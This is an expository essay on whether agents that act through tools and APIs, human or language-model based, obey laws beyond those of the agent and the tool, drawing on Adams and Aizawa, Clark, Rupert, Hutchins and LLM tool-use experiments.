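# Are there predictive laws for agents that act through tools and APIs?

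## What it would mean for tool use to have laws

Psychologists have found many regularities in what people do unaided. For instance, people recall the first and last items of a list better than the ones in between. Philosophers of cognitive science dispute whether a person and a tool taken together obey laws of their own. Two of them, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, answered no in *The bounds of cognition* (2001). The same question now arises for systems built on language models, which use software tools to look things up, run programs and send messages.

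Adams and Aizawa begin with the problem of multiplying 347 by 957. Someone doing it in their head works out the partial products (347 times 7 is 2,429, times 50 is 17,350, times 900 is 312,300) and adds them to get 332,079, while remembering each carried digit, keeping the tens separate from the hundreds and tracking which steps are done. With pencil and paper the procedure is the same, but the carried digits and completed steps are recorded on the page, and the person can keep the columns aligned by sight. As Adams and Aizawa point out, the person using pencil and paper draws on a different set of mental capacities, and usually finishes faster and with fewer mistakes.

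A language model can also get the answer from a separate program. In one experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a model could either answer an arithmetic problem directly or write the word CALCULATOR followed by an expression. If it wrote the expression, a program evaluated it and took the result as the model's answer. To solve 347 times 957 this way, the model would only have to copy the two numbers into the expression.

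Here, an agent is a person or an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, and a tool is something outside the agent that it uses to pursue that goal. An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop through software tools. It reaches those tools through an API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. The definition in *API*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes a "well-defined syntax". The calculator, for example, accepts only numbers, fractions, parentheses and four operators, so it can't process a question in English. A tool call is one API request and its reply.

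According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the model only produces a structured request for the call. Other code runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation, where the model can act on it. (The calculator experiment stopped after the first result because that was also the final answer.) This other code is part of the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its loop.

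Small changes in the harness can matter a lot. The calculator experiment used two families of models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and the Gemma-3 model never called the calculator under the instructions written for Qwen3, so the researchers had to write different ones for it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, notes that two commercial products can share a model and still feel completely different to use. This makes the boundary between agent and tool harder to draw than it is for a person with a pencil. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that when engineers test "an agent", they test the model and the harness together. Anyone who proposes a law for AI agents therefore has to specify whether it concerns the model alone, the model in one harness, or the model in any harness.

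Models can also multiply without a calculator, either with no written working, which is roughly like mental arithmetic, or with written working, which is roughly like arithmetic on paper. Most of the models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications with no written working, but even frontier models couldn't do five-digit ones this way. Written working helps, though models can make mistakes in it too. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reproduces a long multiplication of 62 by 79 in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, found both partial products correctly (558 and 4,340) but added them up to 4,858 instead of 4,898.

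### What can count as a law

The strictest kind of law has no exceptions. The usual example is Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, which in classical physics applies to every body without the qualification "unless something interferes". Philosophers long took such laws as the standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), they considered biology, psychology and economics defective for lacking them, until the success of biology in particular made that view hard to maintain.

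Economists use a weaker kind of law. By the law of demand, as the encyclopedia states it, a rise in demand for a good raises its price if there is perfect competition and supply is unchanged. This is a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") law. The phrase covers two kinds of condition, and the law of demand has both. Some factors must stay the same, as supply must here, and others must be absent, such as a government that caps the price.

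The second condition is harder to handle. Without the clause, the law is false, because something eventually interferes. With the clause, it may mean only that prices rise except when they don't, which no observation could contradict. A scientist can avoid this problem by listing the interfering factors in advance, but some lists have no end, such as a list of everything that might stop a bird from flying. The first condition is easier to handle because an experimenter can split a group at random, change one factor for half of the people, and compare the halves without knowing what all the other factors are.

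A statistical regularity with a stated range is weaker still. It is a pattern in rates or averages that somebody has measured over certain cases and claims for those cases. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter and Jerzak (2026) gave models multiplication problems as numerals, number words, images and speech. Accuracy fell sharply as the arithmetic load grew, often to nearly zero once their measure of load passed 100. This result describes these models on these problems, and a later model might well break the pattern.

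Regularities of AI agents will mostly be of this statistical sort, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. We can hope to predict how often it succeeds. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent.

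To count as having laws, tool use should have to show regularities about as good as those found in people without tools. It would be unfair to insist on the strictest of these standards. The regularities of human memory that Adams and Aizawa contrast with tool use, such as the better recall of first and last items, also have exceptions, and they describe them only as apparently "law-like". If "law" meant what it means for Newton, neither tool use nor psychology would have laws, and comparing them would be pointless.

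### Predicting and explaining

A regularity can be excellent for forecasting without revealing the cause. Adams and Aizawa give an example from population genetics, where the heritability of a trait can be defined by an equation relating the average among parents to the average among their offspring. The equation doesn't mention genes, so wealth can be highly heritable by this definition. One could forecast the wealth of a group of children fairly well from that of their parents without knowing whether the money came through bequest, schooling or family connections. The oscillator in physics is a similarly broad category that covers anything that moves or changes periodically, such as a pendulum, a hydrogen molecule or a pair of stars.

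In the multiplication study, a separate test was needed to move from predicting failure towards explaining it. The falling curve is enough to predict that a model will fail on a heavy problem, but not to determine whether the model misread the digits or read them correctly and then miscalculated. Balter and Jerzak tested whether the models could perceive the same content, and found them right more than 99% of the time even where their multiplication had largely broken down. The main fault therefore lay in the calculation, which a more precise curve could not have shown.

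People want different things from a law of tool use. A good forecast may be enough for someone deciding whether to hand a task to an AI agent. But predicting what will happen after the tools change requires some idea of why the forecast worked, because without an explanation we can't tell when it will stop holding.

### Regularities of the whole, and additional laws

Two claims about an agent and its tool are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that some regularity holds of the pair, which we can call a system-level regularity. The stronger claim is that the regularity does not follow from the laws of the agent and the laws of the tool, taken separately, and so would be an additional law. Adams and Aizawa deny that there are such laws when they write that there are no laws of humans and their tool use "over and above" those of human cognition and of the physical tools. They do not dispute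 the weaker claim. They are willing to treat a person and the lopping shears they use to cut branches as a single system, but add that what happens in the muscles does not thereby spread into the blades.

A toy case makes the gap between the claims visible. Suppose that an agent thinks, then starts a machine, then waits for it to finish. If *h* is the thinking time and *m* the machine time, the total is

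*T* = *h* + *m*.

In the video game Tetris, players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, report measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that a player takes about 200 milliseconds to select the rotation button and the computer takes about 100 more to rotate the shape on the screen. The total is about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 for the same rotation done mentally. You could not find that total by studying only the player or only the computer, so it is a regularity of the whole system. But it is not an additional law, because anyone who had timed each part separately could have predicted it. If a faster computer rotated the shape in 50 milliseconds, the same person could predict a new total of 250.

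To derive the total time, we also need to know how the agent and machine fit together. Suppose an agent thinks for two seconds about its next step and a program runs for three. The two jobs take five seconds if one follows the other, but only three if they run at the same time. Adding the times gives the wrong answer in the second case, but the separate times still determine the total once we know whether one job waits for the other. John Stuart Mill thought of economics in this way. In an 1843 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we can study the causes one at a time, and that the law of their joint effect is "compounded" of the laws of each.

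The case is harder if the tool changes how the agent behaves. Suppose people think longer before each move when the machine is slow, because a wrong move wastes more time. Then *h* depends on *m*, and a thinking time measured with a fast machine will give the wrong total for a slow one. Is this dependence an additional law? A follower of Adams and Aizawa could answer that how people respond to delays is part of human psychology, so the total still follows from the laws of the mind and of the machine, provided we state the laws of the mind fully enough.

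This answer is fair if psychologists could have learned how people respond to delays from other studies, such as studies of people waiting for buses. It is much less convincing if the only way to learn how *h* varies is to watch people use this very machine. In that case the "laws of the mind" include a fact about the combination of person and machine, and any regularity could be made to follow from the parts in the same way. A fair test would measure the agent without the tool in question and the tool without the agent, record how the two connect, and predict what they will do together before observing it. If such predictions kept missing a stable pattern, that would be evidence for an additional law. A single missed prediction would be weak evidence, because causes in even moderately complex systems usually interact, as the encyclopedia notes, and a better account of the parts may have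 covered the interaction.

### The extended mind thesis

The argument about laws grew out of a more famous one about where the mind ends. Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis holds that things outside the body can literally be part of a person's thinking. In their best-known example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, wants to see the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers contend that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened it. Their principle is that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking inside the head. On this view, a person and a tool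 that act on each other in the right way form a "coupled system" that is cognitive in its own right.

Whether tool use has laws does not depend on whether cognition extends beyond the brain. In a later chapter, *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa reject extended cognition as firmly as before, but they welcome scientific work on how brains and tools interact, including human factors, the study of how people deal with products and procedures. They add that a scientific category covering both brain and tool would not be enough to show that cognition extends beyond the brain, since physics and biology may well have such categories already. One could therefore discover an additional law of people with calculators and still believe that all the thinking happens in the head. One could also count Otto's notebook as part of his mind and find no interesting law that covers people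 and notebooks. The two debates are still connected, because Adams and Aizawa use the supposed absence of such laws as a reason to doubt that a science of extended cognition will ever emerge. A clear example of such a law would remove that reason, though it would not by itself prove Clark and Chalmers right.

Adams and Aizawa hold that there are no laws for people with tools beyond the laws of human cognition and those of the tools. Their opponents reply that a person and a tool working closely together show regularities that neither has alone. Another reply is that we should ask how far a relationship keeps holding when someone deliberately changes the conditions, rather than ask for laws.

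## Adams and Aizawa: no laws beyond those of the mind and of the tool

Most of Adams and Aizawa's 2001 paper concerns where thinking takes place. They hold that human cognitive processes are in fact intracranial, which means that they happen inside the brain. Their opponents hold that some are transcranial, and span the brain and things outside it. The argument about laws takes up about two pages near the end, where Adams and Aizawa answer an objection that they raise against themselves. They don't number its steps, but we can reconstruct it like this:

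1. Scientists usually group processes by their underlying causes, and the causes at work in brains are very different from those at work in tools.
2. Scientists sometimes group things that work in very different ways, but such a group supports a science only if interesting regularities hold across it.
3. Human memory, perception and thought show such regularities when people work without tools.
4. People remember, perceive and think with such a variety of tools that interesting regularities are unlikely to hold across all the combinations.
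5. Therefore there are no laws of people and their tools beyond the laws of human cognition and the laws of the tools, and a science of transcranial cognition is unlikely to emerge.

### Sorting processes by their causes

The first premise is a version of the old idea that scientists try to carve nature at its joints. Adams and Aizawa illustrate it with Francis Bacon's search for the cause of heat. Bacon listed hot things, including the sun's rays, meteors, damp hay, horse dung and vinegar that burns the skin, and looked for what they had in common. They have no common cause. Physicists explain the heat of friction, biologists explain decomposition, and chemists explain reactions that give off heat.

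Their second example comes from the late nineteenth century, when some biologists thought that offspring could inherit characteristics their parents had acquired during life. These biologists cited cases in which, it later turned out, a mother had caught a disease and infected her child in the womb. Infection can look like inheritance, but it passes a foreign organism to the child, while inheritance works through genetic material in the parents' sex cells. Once biologists understood the difference, they had one less reason to believe that acquired characteristics are inherited.

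Adams and Aizawa apply the same reasoning to cases where a brain and a tool produce the same result. When a Tetris player presses the rotation button, a circuit closes and changes how electrons strike the screen, which is nothing like what happens in the brain of someone who rotates the shape mentally. A computer could in principle hold a conversation by looking up its replies in a stored list of all sensible conversations, but Adams and Aizawa wouldn't count this as thinking. In a later chapter, they compare two ways to stop a garage door from closing on somebody. A person can watch the doorway, or a light beam can cross it and the door can rise when something blocks the beam. Both methods detect people, but studying the beam wouldn't teach us much about human vision.

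These examples show that a tool and a brain can do the same job in different ways. That gives some reason to expect different regularities from each, but the examples don't yet show whether a person and a tool together have regularities of their own.

### The objection from oscillators and heritability

Adams and Aizawa admit that scientists don't always sort things by cause. Researchers who study animal communication cover insect pheromones, threat displays in fish, territory marking in birds and human language, which all work by different means. That science may still be immature, but Adams and Aizawa accept that mature sciences have such categories too. Population geneticists can define heritability without mentioning genes, and physicists count both a pendulum and a pair of stars as oscillators.

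They also accept that their opponents may be proposing another one. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard a US navy ship, treated the team on the bridge as a single computational system. The mathematics of digital computation might cover people and their instruments, just as the mathematics of oscillation covers pendulums and stars. Another candidate is dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time.

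This concession changes what Adams and Aizawa have to show. A pendulum and a hydrogen molecule work very differently, yet physicists have good reason to group them. If the force that pulls something back towards its resting position is proportional to its distance *x* from that position, then

d²*x*/d*t*² = −*ω*²*x*,

and it moves back and forth with a period of 2π/*ω*, whatever its material and whatever supplies the force. The category is useful because this equation holds across so much of it. Adams and Aizawa therefore can't rest their case on the different causes at work in brains and tools. They have to argue that people with tools share nothing comparable to this equation, and they do so with three cases.

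### Memory aids, instruments and computers

The first case is memory. People recall the first and last items of a list best (the primacy and recency effects), and they remember more when they group items into chunks, for instance by treating the digits 19452001 as two dates. They also remember images, faces, smells and lists of words in different ways. Adams and Aizawa compare these regularities with the aids that people use, such as photo albums, databases, address books, to-do lists and string tied around a finger. The first name in an address book is no more likely to be preserved than one in the middle, and the string doesn't record what its owner wanted to remember. It is hard to think of anything interesting that is true both of people who use address books and of people who use string.

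The psychologist Merlin Donald had already compared memories in the brain with written and other external records, which he regarded as part of human memory. He noted that memory in the brain has limited capacity and limited ways of retrieving things, whereas external records have almost no such limits. Adams and Aizawa think he described the differences correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. If external records lack these limits, the psychological laws that describe the limits don't apply to them.

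In the second case, perception, Adams and Aizawa cite a law by which a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus that causes it. They call it Weber's law, but psychologists usually credit it to Gustav Fechner. Ernst Weber's own law concerns the smallest difference that a person can notice between two stimuli, which is roughly a constant fraction *k* of the stimulus *I*:

Δ*I* / *I* = *k*.

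If *k* were 2% for weights, someone who could just tell 100 grams from 102 could also just tell 200 from 204. Fechner added the assumption that each just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. Equal steps in sensation then correspond to equal ratios between stimuli, so the strength *S* of the sensation is

*S* = *c* ln(*I*/*I*₀),

where *I*₀ is the weakest stimulus the person can detect and *c* is a constant. The wrong name makes no difference to the argument.

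Adams and Aizawa contrast these laws with people who use telescopes, electron microscopes, sonar, radar detectors or night-vision goggles. They expect no interesting regularities across all of these, and suggest that a theory that covered them might turn out to be just physics. A simplified example shows why this is plausible. Suppose night-vision goggles multiply the brightness of everything by *g*. Two lights of brightness *I* and *I* + Δ*I* then reach the eye as *gI* and *g*(*I* + Δ*I*). Their ratio is unchanged, so the wearer can still just notice a difference of the fraction *k*, but can do so in much dimmer surroundings. This is a regularity of the whole system but not an additional law, because it follows from Weber's law and the physics of the goggles. If a radar detector makes the same beep for every signal, the driver can't tell a strong signal from a weak one. We can predict what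 each person will notice by considering the person and the device separately, but the two results have little in common.

The third case is thought, where people show regularities in how they judge probabilities and draw deductive inferences. But a person with a computer has, in effect, the computer's capacities, so Adams and Aizawa expect a theory of such pairs to "collapse into the theory of digital computation". Analogue devices such as slide rules, which represent numbers as lengths, might extend people's abilities in other ways. They think the result would be an unscientific "motley" of capacities.

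This case is weaker than the other two. We can use the theory of digital computation to work out which problems a computer can solve in principle and how many steps it needs, but not how often people type the wrong formula, how long they take, or whether they use the computer at all. In the calculator experiment described earlier, one model never called its calculator when given instructions written for another model. Nobody could have predicted this from the theory of computation. Adams and Aizawa could reply that such facts belong to the psychology of the user. If so, the theory of people with computers doesn't reduce to the theory of computers, but their claim that there are no additional laws could still be true.

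### How confident Adams and Aizawa are

Adams and Aizawa state flatly that there are no such laws, but they are more tentative about their reasons. They "speculate" that the chances of interesting regularities across memory aids are "slim to none", and they end the paper by calling their expectation a bet.

Adams and Aizawa also don't think that cognition has to stay inside the head. They accept that digestion can take place outside an animal's body, since some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the partly digested material, and they think cognition could have turned out to be like this. But they consider it very unlikely that a tool in our hands has the cognitive properties of a brain, about as unlikely as Aizawa, who claims no athletic ability, hitting a hole in one on his first attempt.

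Measurements could refute a claim of this kind. Adams and Aizawa support it with lists of very different tools, but cite no study in which researchers looked for regularities in how people use them and found none. The lists make it believable that nothing interesting holds across all the tools. They are much weaker evidence that nothing interesting holds within any one group, such as written lists or computer displays.

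### Two conceptions of cognition

To avoid a quarrel over the word "cognition", Adams and Aizawa propose using it in two senses. In the old-fashioned sense, cognition consists of particular kinds of processing that involve "non-derived" representations. In the radical sense, it is whatever their opponents define it to be, as long as the definition covers processes that span the brain and its tools. Adams and Aizawa expect a natural science of cognition in the old-fashioned sense but not in the radical sense. They also expect that the processes that belong together will turn out to be inside the skull, though they don't think being there is what makes them belong together.

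A representation has derived content if its meaning depends on people's conventions. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook refer to a street because English speakers use them that way. According to Adams and Aizawa, Inga's thought about the street has non-derived content, because its meaning doesn't depend on any convention. They think a process must involve some non-derived content to be cognitive.

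The argument about laws does not need this distinction. The time Otto takes to find an address might depend in a regular way on the length of his notebook, regardless of how the words in it got their meaning. Similarly, oscillators follow their equation without representing anything.

Adams and Aizawa also treat the two senses unevenly. They outline the old-fashioned sense but leave the radical one unspecified, and complain that their opponents haven't specified it. It is easy to doubt that a science will emerge from an unspecified category that might include every tool. A more specific proposal, such as a single category for biological memory and written records, would be a better test.

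### Memory experiments and notebooks

The philosopher Robert Rupert examined that proposal in much more detail in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He asked whether written records behave like human memory on measures psychologists use, such as how quickly people learn something and what makes them forget it. Adams and Aizawa later recommended the paper as a development of their argument.

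In Rupert's first experiment, participants learn to respond to one word with another, for example to a man's name with his wife's name. Once they have learned a list of couples that includes John and Sally, the experimenters tell them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and ask them to learn the new pairs, such as John and Mary. Participants learn these new pairs significantly more slowly than the first list, and more slowly than a list of entirely new names. Psychologists call this effect negative transfer. It seems to arise because people find it hard to suppress the old association between John and Sally.

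Rupert then imagines the same task with a notebook. The experimenter dictates the first list, and the participant writes it down, uses it to answer some questions and puts it aside. The experimenter then dictates the second list. Rupert sees no reason why the first list should make it harder to write down the second, or to read it out afterwards. There should be no learning curve, because anyone who can take dictation and read their own handwriting should get every pair right the first time. People do lose notebooks, but he sees no reason why they should lose lists at the same rate as they forget them.

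Rupert adds the generation effect, which improves memory, because one might object that negative transfer is a malfunction and that a theory of people with tools need only match human memory when it works well. In 1969 Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave one group sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and asked another group to make up their own. When they later gave both groups the first word of each pair and asked for the second, the group that had made up its own sentences did significantly better.

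Rupert describes two notebook versions of this experiment. In the first, the experimenter writes all the pairs and sentences in the participants' notebooks. Half of the sentences might come from the experimenter and half from the participants, but he expects participants to do about equally well with both because they can look up the answers. In the second, the participants write the entries themselves. This might help them find an entry in a cluttered notebook, but it would help as much with dictated sentences as with their own. They could also write everything on one page, which would remove the difference.

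His third example is conversation. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and the philosopher Mark Rowlands argued from this that working memory, which handles information during a complex task, must consist largely of things outside the head. Rupert replies that two people in a long conversation each keep track of what the other has said, what it was a reply to and what remains unanswered. Someone who tried to do this by writing notes and flipping back through them would ruin the conversation. Rupert cites the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, who proposed that people keep a few cues in short-term memory that give quick access to much larger structures in long-term memory. Something of this sort must be possible, since chess grandmasters can play up to thirty games at once without seeing the boards.

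The experiments on unaided memory are real, but the notebook versions are thought experiments. Real notebooks might also produce some interference. For example, someone who wrote both lists of couples on facing pages might well read from the wrong one. Rupert allows that people might be able to design an external store that shows the same effects as memory, but he argues that these effects are unavoidable only when people rely on their memories.

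If Rupert's predictions are right, people with notebooks also behave in regular ways. They learn a list of pairs at the first attempt, an earlier list doesn't slow them down, and it makes no difference who thought of the linking sentences. These system-level regularities differ from those of unaided memory. But Rupert infers them from the properties of a notebook and the abilities of a person who can read and write, so they don't look like additional laws. His examples therefore support Adams and Aizawa's claim that there are no laws beyond those of the parts, but not the idea that people with memory aids show no regularities worth stating.

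### Is a broader category of memory any use?

Someone who wants to put notebooks and brains in one category can define memory more loosely. Rupert considers a definition on which a person remembers any information they have some sort of access to. He calls this "generic memory". It includes Otto's notebook, but it also implies that a person who lives in a library remembers everything in its books.

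Rupert asks what such a category would explain. The person in the library can answer many hard questions, but so can most other people with enough time and motivation. To explain who answers correctly, and how quickly, we need to know whether they recall the answer or look it up on the shelves, which the loose definition deliberately leaves out. Like the category of oscillators, generic memory covers very different things, but it has nothing like the equation that makes the category of oscillators useful.

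Memory inside the head seems to have more unity. Rupert cites the psychologist John Anderson, who found that power functions fit much of the data on learning and forgetting. In a simple case, the strength of a memory after a time *t* might be

*R* = *a* *t*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.5, the memory would be half as strong whenever the time since learning became four times as long, so that most of the forgetting would happen early. Curves of this general shape appear in a variety of experiments. Rupert sees little reason to expect them from external records, and it would indeed be strange if the entries in an address book faded in this way.

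Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, restated the argument as a dilemma. If we define memory by its detailed behaviour, external records don't qualify, but if we define it loosely enough to include them, the category explains too little to be scientifically useful. Rupert accepts that a broad category can be real, though some critics had taken him to mean that only detailed ones are legitimate. The broad category has to pass a test he calls "tweak and extend", in which researchers begin with a model that works for one case, then adjust its parameters or add terms to cover others. The category is real if the models of all the cases overlap substantially, but not if each case needs a new model.

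A shared name can still be convenient. Rupert compares "memory" with "Bell Labs research", a phrase that covers many inventions without implying that they have anything deep in common. He suspects that memory fails his test even within the human brain, because psychologists need many different models for its different forms. As far as he could tell, none of the hundreds of researchers at a large 2011 conference on memory presented work on memory in general.

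This last suspicion creates a problem for Adams and Aizawa, who argue that human memory has regularities but memory aids have none in common. If human memory is a collection of different things, its best regularities belong to particular tasks, such as recalling a list of words. We should compare these tasks with particular uses of particular tools, such as looking up a name in an alphabetical list. It would be unfair to let psychologists study one task at a time but require anyone who studies tools to find one law that covers both photo albums and string.

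### Does the variety of tools rule out laws?

The fourth premise is about all tools together, but the conclusion rules out additional laws for any tool at all, which is a much stronger claim. No interesting law covers everything that people call a machine, but the engineer Sadi Carnot discovered a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine, whether it burns coal or petrol. Similarly, there might be good laws for people with one class of tools even if there are none for people with tools in general.

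For example, suppose that people find a name in an alphabetical list by opening it in the middle, deciding which half contains the name, and repeating this with the remaining half. If each decision takes *b* seconds and everything else takes *a* seconds, then the time to find a name among *n* names is about

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*.

Doubling the length of the list would add only *b* seconds. If people did search this way, the same equation would cover address books, dictionaries, card files and lists on a screen, despite their different materials. It wouldn't apply to string around a finger, but that wouldn't make it uninteresting. Psychologists have measured laws of this general sort for people who point at targets and steer along paths.

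Adams and Aizawa could accept the equation but deny that it is an additional law, because we could derive it from how quickly people compare words and how the list is arranged, without watching anybody use an address book. This is their best answer, but it doesn't depend on the variety of tools, and it would be just as good if alphabetical lists were the only tools people had. The variety of tools also gives us no reason to think that the behaviour of each person-tool pair follows from its parts. Adams and Aizawa therefore need a separate argument for that half of their claim, and the 2001 paper doesn't contain one. That argument would have to come from cases like the night-vision goggles, where the laws of the parts are enough to predict the result.

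Adams and Aizawa returned to the subject in a 2008 book with the same title as their paper and in several later papers. In one of these, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), they replied to Andy Clark, who had objected that philosophers shouldn't predict from the armchair what scientists will find. They answered that their view rests on evidence and agrees with scientific orthodoxy, and that Clark hadn't given a single example of the kind of regularity they doubt. Asking for an example is reasonable, but most of their evidence is that brains and devices process information differently, for instance that a DVD player can't recognise faces and a brain can't play a DVD. We can't predict from this difference what a person and a device will do together.

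In the 2010 paper, Adams and Aizawa also respond to the objection that human cognition is itself a mixture. They accept that the brain may work by many different principles, but distinguish this "multiplicity" from the "motley" of tools. Genes, the environment and the properties of nerve cells limit what a brain can become, so the list of its principles should be finite. People can make tools out of anything, working by any number of principles, so the list of tools is open-ended. They add that the brain may well be a natural kind (a group whose members share enough causal structure to support predictions from one to another), while tools are artefacts.

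The distinction explains why a law of all tools is unlikely. It doesn't count against laws of narrower classes of tools, because some groups within an open-ended list can still be regular. It also doesn't matter much that tools are artefacts, since a clock's pendulum is an artefact and obeys the equation for oscillators. Tools are also less varied than the things people could make, because designers have to fit them to human hands, eyes and memories, and people stop using the ones that fit badly. This might give different tools something in common, although Adams and Aizawa could say that any such regularity comes from the people who use them.

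Adams and Aizawa also argue that even if there were a science of people with tools, the processes inside the brain would still differ from those that extend beyond it, and we could still reserve the word "cognition" for the former. With this reply they could keep their view about where thinking happens, but they would give up the claim that a science of transcranial processes won't emerge, which is the claim that matters here.

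In "Why the Mind Is Still in the Head", Adams and Aizawa suppose that the brain has natural laws of its own, different from the physical, chemical and biological laws that apply both inside and outside the skull. But they add that describing psychology in terms of mechanisms instead of laws wouldn't affect their dispute with those who think the mind extends beyond the head.

In 2004 Rupert gave a practical reason, drawn partly from AI, to study the agent apart from its surroundings. He pointed out that researchers who build a program to diagnose diseases want one that works for any patient, not a system made up of the program and one particular patient. The program's intelligence lies largely in its ability to cope with different circumstances, so it makes sense to look for regularities in the part that stays the same from one patient to the next.

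This reasoning applies only partly to today's AI agents. A developer can connect the same model to a calculator, a search engine or a company's payment system, or write a new tool that works on a principle nobody has used before. The programs behind the APIs are as open-ended as Adams and Aizawa's motley. But the harness usually stays the same from one task to the next, and the model uses all these programs by writing structured requests and reading the replies. A law covering everything agents could do with tools looks unlikely for the reasons Adams and Aizawa give, but those reasons don't rule out laws of how a model in a given harness chooses its tools, words its requests and recovers from its errors.

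## The reply that a person and a tool form a system with its own regularities

Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark, who proposed the extended mind thesis, of wrongly concluding that an object is part of someone's thinking merely because it interacts with them. They opened one paper with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark (2010) replied that the two sides were largely talking past each other. He asks when an object works as part of a larger process that amounts to thinking. He doesn't claim that the pencil itself thinks, just as a single neuron doesn't.

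If such larger processes exist, they might have their own laws. Clark gives several reasons to expect this, but most of them come from the debate about where the mind is, and they don't all apply to the debate about laws.

### Systems made of unlike parts

Clark accepts that notebooks and brains work very differently. But he points out that chemists and geologists also use different vocabularies and techniques, and this didn't prevent a science of geochemistry. He adds that researchers have found power laws that describe systems as different as ant colonies and the World Wide Web.

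A tool is often worth using because it works differently from the brain. On Clark's account, brains are good at recognising patterns and learning slowly from repeated examples, while the words in a notebook stay unchanged. If Otto's notebook blurred and lost entries as human memory does, it would follow more of the laws of memory but be of little use to him.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the parts of a system must obey the same laws before the system can have any, but it doesn't show that a system of unlike parts has laws beyond those of its parts. One of Clark's examples is the study of home audio, which deals with many kinds of factors and forces. He allows that it may not be a unified science and says only that it is a coherent topic of investigation. Adams and Aizawa could agree, since an engineer can use electronics and acoustics to work out how a stereo will sound.

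The argument better supports the claim about where the mind is. If the parts of a mind needn't resemble each other, we can't exclude Otto's notebook from his mind just because it doesn't work like a brain.

### A brain as mixed as the tools

Clark also doubts that the processes inside the head have much in common. People seem to use one kind of processing to see things consciously and another to guide fine movements by sight. Psychologists also distinguish slow, controlled mental processes, which get much worse when a person has other things to think about, from fast, automatic ones, which are little affected. The philosopher Neil Levy concluded that if regularities pick out natural kinds, the mind is at least two natural kinds. Clark suspects that processes that loop through the outside world differ from inner ones no more than the inner ones differ from one another.

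If Clark is right, what Rupert suspected of memory is true of the whole mind. But finding that the brain is also a mixture doesn't give us a law for the brain or for a person with a tool. The regularities Clark mentions belong to controlled and automatic processes separately, and Adams and Aizawa say the same about people and tools. To refute them in this way, Clark would need a further law about how the two work together.

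### A world that studies only the hippocampus

Clark thinks Adams and Aizawa make the same mistake about tools that some philosophers make in a world he imagines. Neuroscientists there have spent half a century studying only the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Eventually a few of them study the rest of the brain and find that some kinds of memory depend on how the hippocampus and the cortex interact. Some philosophers object that the other regions don't do what the hippocampus does, so only the hippocampus really thinks, and the others merely send it inputs and receive its outputs.

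Adams and Aizawa reply that the whole brain is cognitive because it processes non-derived representations throughout, not because the rest of it is connected to the hippocampus. They add that the philosophers in the story have a point, since the hippocampus may well process information in a distinctive way. This is a fair reply about where thinking happens, because Clark's story gets us to agree that the whole brain thinks but doesn't show that the connections are our reason for agreeing.

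The story is more useful in the debate about laws. Suppose someone in that world had claimed, before anyone looked, that there were no laws of the hippocampus and cortex together beyond the laws of each. This would have been a guess, and the lack of known counterexamples would have been poor evidence for it. Clark says that our own situation is similar, because scientists have mostly studied what happens inside the head. But he stipulates that the researchers in his story find important interactions, so we can't assume that researchers who study people with tools will find equally important ones.

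### Fixing a ship's position

Hutchins, whose work on navigation Adams and Aizawa discuss, did look at people and their instruments together. When a navy ship was near land, a team on the bridge fixed its position every few minutes. Hutchins describes roughly these steps:

1. Sailors on each side of the ship point sighting telescopes at landmarks, such as a lighthouse, and read each landmark's direction from a compass scale.
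2. They report these bearings by telephone to a recorder, who writes them in a log.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported angle. The ship must be somewhere on each line, so it is where the lines cross.
4. Three lines rarely cross at exactly one point. They usually form a triangle, and a large triangle warns the plotter that one of the bearings is wrong.
5. The plotter uses the ship's course and speed to predict its next position, and chooses landmarks for the next round. At 10 knots, for example, it will travel half a nautical mile in three minutes.

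None of the sailors performs the whole calculation. A direction becomes a number on a scale, then a spoken number, a written one and finally a pencil line. Hutchins's main generalisation is that a team can have abilities and weaknesses that none of its members has, and that these depend on how the members divide the work and communicate. For instance, a sailor who misreads the scale has no way to notice the error, but the plotter can catch it from the size of the triangle.

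On one occasion the ship's gyrocompass, which points to true north, failed as the ship was entering harbour. The team had to use a magnetic compass and calculate each bearing:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north, and the relative bearing is the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. Doing the whole sum separately for three landmarks takes nine additions. But the compass heading, deviation and variation add up to the ship's true heading, so if the heading stays the same, the team can add them once and then add each relative bearing, which takes five additions in total. Hutchins found that the team settled into an efficient division of labour that used this grouping, though nobody had planned it.

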